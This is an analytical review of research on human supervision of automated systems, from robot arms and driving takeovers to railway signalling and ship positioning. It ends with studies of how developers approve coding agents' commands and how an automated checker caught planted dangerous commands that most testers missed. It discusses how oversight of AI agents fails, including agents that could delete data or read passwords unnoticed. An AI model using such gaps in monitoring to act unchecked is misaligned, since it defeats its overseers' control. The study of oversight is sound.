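This fits the acceptance formula, in which leaving more decisions unchecked helps if R, the machine's accuracy, exceeds H, the accuracy after a human check. Trust is roughly a person's estimate of R, and self-confidence is roughly her estimate of H. If she rates the machine 7 out of 10 and herself 9, she has good reason to check its work, even though her trust is fairly high.

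In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, however, self-confidence predicted neither behaviour nor performance. Trust during training predicted how readily people later accepted the system's "let pass" signals (r = 0.31), but not how they responded to its alarms.

Trust may also have little effect in some circumstances. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust affects dependence only when people clearly have a choice and face some risk. An overloaded operator may not feel that she has a choice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that a hard task can lead people to defer to automation even when they would judge better alone.

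### A robot arm that was nearly always right

None of the vehicle and robot experiments that varied autonomy reported trust separately at each level. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, did so with a robot arm. Twenty-four people used a hand controller to guide the arm, which was in the next room, along a curve for ten seconds at a time, while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard. A computer blended their commands with the robot's own:

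u = γuᵣ + (1 − γ)uₕ

Here u is the position sent to the arm, uᵣ is the robot's choice and uₕ is the human's. The researchers compared γ = 0.2, where the human had most of the control, with γ = 0.8, where the robot did. Participants steered in both conditions, so the experiment did not compare two kinds of supervision.

With higher autonomy, participants trusted the robot more, and the average tracking error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 centimetres. Across both conditions, higher trust was associated with lower error (correlation of −0.56).

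These figures do not show that trust helped people perform well, because the robot's command was always the correct point on the curve. If participants had steered equally well in both conditions and the arm had carried out every command perfectly, reducing the human's share from 0.8 to 0.2 would have cut the error to a quarter, or 0.54 centimetres. The actual error was larger, so the figures can be explained without any improvement in how people steered.

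The robot's share of control therefore made the results more accurate, and participants could see on the screen how well the arm was following the curve. If they trusted a robot that performed well, autonomy would raise both trust and accuracy, and the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The published effect sizes allow a rough estimate. The level of autonomy accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in trust and 75 percent of the variation in error. If trust and accuracy were unrelated among people at the same level of autonomy, the overall correlation would still be:

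r = −√(0.23 × 0.75) ≈ −0.42

That accounts for most of the reported −0.56. The rest implies a correlation of about −0.3 between trust and error within each level, but a sample of 24 people is too small to estimate this precisely. Performance could also affect trust, since someone who struggles to follow the curve may blame the robot. Pan and colleagues lean towards this explanation and acknowledge that participants may just have felt comfortable with a robot that performed well.

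Trust also had almost no way to affect accuracy here, because the researchers fixed the robot's share of control. Participants who trusted the robot couldn't give it more of the work. They could only steer less carefully, which would have increased the error. A better test would include a highly autonomous robot that follows the curve badly. If trust depends on performance, people should trust that robot less than an accurate one with little autonomy.

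### Drivers who waited for instructions

A correlation between trust and performance can also depend on the display. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) examined how trust related to performance on the second task in the driving experiment with spoken messages described earlier. The 30 drivers searched a touchscreen for the letter Q among Os, and had to take over when a stopped vehicle blocked their lane. They drove once with no messages, once with a simple warning, and once with a warning followed by "Take control now" or "No action needed".

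With the fullest messages, drivers who trusted the car more completed more searches. With the simple warning or no message, trust made little difference. Petersen and colleagues describe this as trust having more effect when awareness is higher, but it was the messages that they varied. The car's autonomy stayed the same. (They report p < 0.001 for the interaction between trust and messages, although their test statistic implies about 0.005, which is still fairly strong evidence.)

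The result makes sense if the messages were reliable, and the researchers mention no missing or false ones. A driver who knew the car would tell her when to act could safely concentrate on the touchscreen. Without instructions, even a driver who trusted the car had to look up and judge whether a stopped vehicle was in her lane.

But the researchers measured performance by the number of searches and didn't subtract drivers' penalties for getting too close to a stopped vehicle. With the simple warning, drivers took over an average of about a second before the warning came. With the fullest messages, they took over about a second after the car told them to. They changed lanes an average of 85 metres from the stopped vehicle, which is less than three seconds away at 70 miles per hour. With the simple warning, the average was 130 metres. More searches therefore don't show better supervision. Drivers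 who wait for instructions could be in serious danger if the instructions don't come.

The researchers also didn't manipulate trust, and drivers rated it after each drive. Drivers who had just completed many searches without incident had good reason to rate their trust in the car highly, so performance may have influenced trust.

### When trust helps and when it harms

The acceptance formula shows how trust could improve overall results and weaken monitoring at the same time. Take the earlier example of the accurate machine (R = 0.95) and supervisors who check at random (H = 0.85), and split the results by whether the machine is right:

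| Share of correct outcomes | Accepts 20% unchecked | Accepts 80% unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| When the machine is right | 88% | 97% |
| When the machine is wrong | 68% | 17% |
| Overall | 87% | 93% |

The more trusting supervisor checks less and does better overall, but catches only 17 percent of the machine's errors, compared with 68 percent for the less trusting one. Trust would therefore appear helpful in a study that measured overall accuracy and harmful in one that staged a failure.

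If a more autonomous machine is also more accurate, at 99 percent, the trusting supervisor's overall advantage grows from 6 to about 8 percentage points, even though she still catches only 17 percent of the errors. Trust then makes more difference to performance, which could explain a closer link between the two without any improvement in monitoring.

The overall figures treat all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. If missing a machine error is c times as harmful as wrongly correcting a good decision, checking less does more harm than good when:

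c > R(1 − H) / ((1 − R)H)

If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, the supervisor should check more when overlooking an error is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as making an unnecessary correction, even though the machine is more accurate than she is. In Tempe, braking unnecessarily would have delayed the car by a few seconds.

### Does trust follow the machine?

A supervisor's trust should change when the machine gets better or worse. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tracked changes in trust among 51 people supervising a simulated team of robots that searched for survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or draw them together to detect survivors more reliably. They also solved subtraction problems and reported increases and decreases in trust in steps of 5 percent.

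The researchers then fitted a model in which trust depends on its previous value and the robots' recent performance:

next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

"Performance" is the recent rate of finding survivors minus a benchmark based on the rate so far. The values of A, B and G depend on whether the recent rate is above or below the benchmark, so trust can fall faster or slower than it rises.

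The researchers sorted participants into three groups. About 59 percent were "ambivalent", gaining and losing trust at similar speeds. Another 33 percent were "pessimistic", losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly, and 8 percent were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 people, which would put four in the optimistic group.

These labels may go beyond what the model shows. For the pessimistic group, the fitted value of B is negative both above and below the benchmark, so within each range, better recent performance predicted slightly lower trust. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust follows the machine's performance.

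The models for the groups had smaller worst-case prediction errors than a single model for everyone, so they could help estimate a supervisor's trust without constantly asking her about it. But Williams and colleagues did not test whether the models predicted how well people supervised. A supervisor's trust could fall quickly because she noticed a real weakness in the system or because she overreacted to a run of bad luck.

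### Telling calibrated trust from lucky trust

A supervisor who trusts every machine completely will do well with an excellent one, but only by luck. Researchers can't use a questionnaire to distinguish her trust from well-calibrated trust in the same machine. They need to see how she behaves when the machine is wrong.

They could start by recording whether she accepts or checks each decision, and whether the machine was right. A simple measure is:

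share of right decisions accepted unchecked − share of wrong decisions accepted unchecked

A supervisor who trusts the machine indiscriminately scores zero, as would both supervisors in the table above. One who knows where the machine tends to fail scores higher. Researchers should also have supervisors do some of the task alone, to find out whether their own judgement is good enough to justify checking the machine.

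The machine's reliability should change during the experiment without an announcement. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes a study in which automation got better for one group and worse for another. It predicted that trust would fall in both groups, because people who meet an unreliable system first may never come to trust it. Reliance should also fall in both groups if it depends on trust, but it should rise in the group whose automation improved if people respond directly to how well the automation works.

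To find out whether trust causes good or bad supervision, researchers also have to change trust while keeping the machine the same. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes an attempt to do this, with one condition meant to make drivers trust the car too much and another too little. The conditions affected drivers' behaviour, but only two items on the trust questionnaire showed a clear effect. The researchers suspect that drivers' stated trust converged quickly once they had used the car. A questionnaire at the end of a drive could therefore miss a difference that had affected behaviour earlier.

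Showing that trust matters more at higher autonomy would take a large study, because researchers have to compare the correlation between trust and performance at two equally accurate levels of autonomy. If the correlation were 0.15 at the lower level and 0.35 at the higher one, they would need about 345 people at each level for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

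## Observation of systems in service

Supervisors at work often have years of experience with their systems and face real consequences if they miss a failure. They also encounter failures so rare that an experiment would probably end before one occurred naturally.

Researchers who observe people at work can't assign them to systems at random, so the supervisors of a more autonomous system may also differ in training or workload. Researchers also seldom know how often the system failed. A supervisor who steps in twice in an hour may have caught every failure, caught only two out of ten, or stepped in when nothing was wrong.

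### Railway signallers who leave the machine alone

On parts of Britain's railway, software called Automated Route Setting (ARS) sets the routes for trains and decides which late trains go first. A signaller monitors it and can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it does. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so the signaller has to predict this from experience.

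In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. An observer sat with each one for 90 minutes and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48 percent of the time only monitoring, 9 percent intervening and 22 percent on "quiet time", such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Quiet time ranged from 4 to 66 percent, but nobody left their desk for more than three minutes at a time. Signallers often intervened after leaning back and watching, so they were evidently still taking in some information.

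The signallers also rated 19 statements about their trust in ARS. The researchers compared eight signallers who intervened little, relative to others at the same workstation, with five who intervened often. Those who intervened little were more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and they trusted it more overall. The groups differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems.

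The evidence for that ranking is weak. The signallers all agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, so their answers on that point couldn't separate the high and low groups, however important performance is. On the one reliability statement that did separate them, the difference (t = 2.43) was nearly as large as on the two statements about understanding (2.85 and 2.78). The groups were also compared on 19 statements for each of three activities, and about three of those 57 tests would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, so some of the differences are probably real, but we can't tell which.

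Causation could also run in either direction. A signaller who understands ARS can predict it and step in only when necessary. But a signaller who keeps stepping in has less chance to learn how ARS behaves, because they see less of what it would have done.

The researchers didn't measure train delays or count necessary interventions, so signallers who intervened little may have been either well calibrated or complacent. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to believe that ARS was right when they were unsure about its decision, which is consistent with either explanation. All of them supervised the same system, so the study shows how supervision varies among experienced signallers but not how it changes when the system does more.

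### Ships held in place by computer

A ship working beside an oil platform may have to stay in one spot despite wind and waves. A dynamic positioning system keeps it there by reading position, wind and motion sensors and adjusting the thrusters. The operator takes over if the system fails or reaches its limits.

For *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making* (2014), Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues interviewed 13 operators with an average of 13 years' experience in the job. The operators described 24 incidents in which routine work suddenly became dangerous, and the researchers reconstructed what the operator had known before each incident began.

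| Before the incident, the operator had | Incidents (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| Identified the event that set it off | 10 |
| Realised that there was a problem | 19 |
| Expected the incident | 5 |

In nine incidents (the paper's abstract says ten), operators realised something was wrong without identifying the cause. Øvergård and colleagues take this as a sign that people can reach comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels of awareness, without the first, perception. But an operator who sees the ship drifting has perceived something important, even if she doesn't yet know that a faulty sensor is responsible. Working out the cause is closer to comprehension.

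Incidents surprised the operators in 19 of 24 cases. The operators seem to have had the most trouble with projection, like the Volvo drivers who hit an object they were looking at. The method exaggerates this difficulty, however, because an operator who foresees a problem and prevents it has no critical incident to describe.

The researchers also included only incidents that the operators had brought under control, so the study can't show how often operators succeed. It shows that experienced operators can sometimes rescue a system after a failure they didn't expect and couldn't explain at the time. But the operators gave their accounts from memory, and people who know how an incident ended may misremember what they knew before it ended.

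### Search robots with and without an operator's help

Neither study could show what would have happened without the supervisor. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested this in field trials modelled on search and rescue. Of the 16 missions they report, four were earlier cave runs with no comparison. In the other 12, three or four ground robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor.

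Two operators, each with about 100 previous runs, searched each of three courses twice. On the first search they could direct the robots, and on the second they could only watch and confirm objects the robots reported. This compares acting with watching, although even on the first search the operators mostly set priorities, steering by hand for only about two minutes per mission.

| Objects found | Operator could direct robots | Operator could only confirm |
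|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

(The researchers give the second total as 81, apparently because they include two objects reported after time ran out.)

Seven of the 11 additional objects came from one pair of missions, in which the robots on their own couldn't get past a narrow gap. In half of the pairs, the operator's help made no difference to the score. The operator was therefore seldom needed but occasionally made a large difference, which is obscured by the average of about two extra objects per mission.

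When operators couldn't direct the robots, they looked at new reports sooner, after an average of 68 seconds instead of 103, and rated their workload lower. This suggests that directing robots had taken attention away from the reports. But the condition in which operators could only watch always came second, with the objects in the same places, so they may just have recognised the objects.

In interviews, the operators described a separate cave run in which they took over because they lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy. Their intervention caused the robots to roll over and damage their hardware. One operator also admitted to intervening more during one mission, possibly because problems with the robots had put him in a bad mood. Intervention helped most in that mission, although he also thought the course might have been harder.

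The operators seem to have learned from watching without being able to intervene. One had expected the robots' choice of route to leave them too little time, but it didn't, and he concluded that he should leave them alone "unless there's a clear-cut reason" to step in. The other saw a robot walk into a grassy area and said he would have moved it away, which might have prevented its fall. So he could recognise a developing problem while only watching. With two expert operators and six pairs of missions, Robinson and colleagues can't show how often supervisors get such judgements right.

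### Tutors who review an AI assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who, unlike the robots' operators, often couldn't see the effect of what they did. For three months, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five past conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

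The tutors found the work repetitive and called it "boring" and "like a chore". They also doubted that their feedback changed anything. It changed the assistant only once, in the ninth week, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students.

At the same time, the researchers added new features to the interface. Tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to review and to share interesting ones with each other. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. But tutors still found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their interventions mattered. The interface could not show them any effect because nobody was using their feedback.

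The tutors always had another conversation to read, so their monotony differed from that of a driver with nothing to do. Lost feedback is a closer parallel, because a tutor who corrected the assistant might see the same mistake again the following week.

Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. That would have been difficult, because the tutors had no agreed standard for good behaviour and noticed that their judgements conflicted. The study therefore shows why supervisors might lose motivation, but not whether these tutors became worse at monitoring.

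### Developers who stop approving each step

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. The user may approve each command before it runs, or let the agent continue and interrupt if something looks wrong. The nuclear procedure experiment tested this same choice between management by consent and management by exception.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use its agent, Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

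One might conclude that experienced users pay closer attention. But an agent that asks permission already stops by itself, so its user has less need to interrupt. Suppose that experience changes only how often people choose automatic approval, and that m and a are the interruption rates with manual and automatic approval. Then

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%. For the change of mode to explain the whole increase, users would have to interrupt 21 times as often with automatic approval. That seems like a lot, so the change of mode probably doesn't explain all of it. This check is rough because the approval figures count sessions and the interruption figures count turns. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who found it unhelpful may have quit before becoming experienced.

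These users may not have paid much attention to the approvals they gave up. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

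Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more requests. That looks like a vigilance decrement, although the testers who reached that many requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. "Auto mode", in which another AI system checks the commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Of the 116 that it let through, testers had rejected only six.

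Anthropic was testing its own product to support a change it wanted to make, and the testers might have been more careful at work, where their own code would be at risk. The announcement doesn't give the number of safe commands auto mode blocked in the test. Even so, a person who misses 86 percent of dangerous commands adds little protection. The test doesn't show that people supervise better in auto mode, because in that mode it measured only what the automated check caught. If the change makes agents safer, it may do so by automating part of the monitoring.

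People keep supervising after they stop approving each command. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46 percent of prompts, even when the agent wrote all the code. They interrupted it during only 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones.

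These figures suggest that users move their attention from individual commands to plans and finished work. This makes sense if the main danger is that the agent misunderstands the task, but less so if the danger lies in the commands themselves. If an agent deletes data or reads a password, for example, the finished code may show no trace of it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often, as did those who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices. Awareness of the risks was apparently not enough to make people check.

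People were already approving most requests without much thought, so fewer approvals probably meant little loss of attention. Their remaining attention seems better placed for catching misunderstandings, but not harmful actions. *SWE-chat* also found that code written entirely by agents introduced security vulnerabilities at 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, even though users who left all the coding to agents objected to the agents' work as often as other users did.
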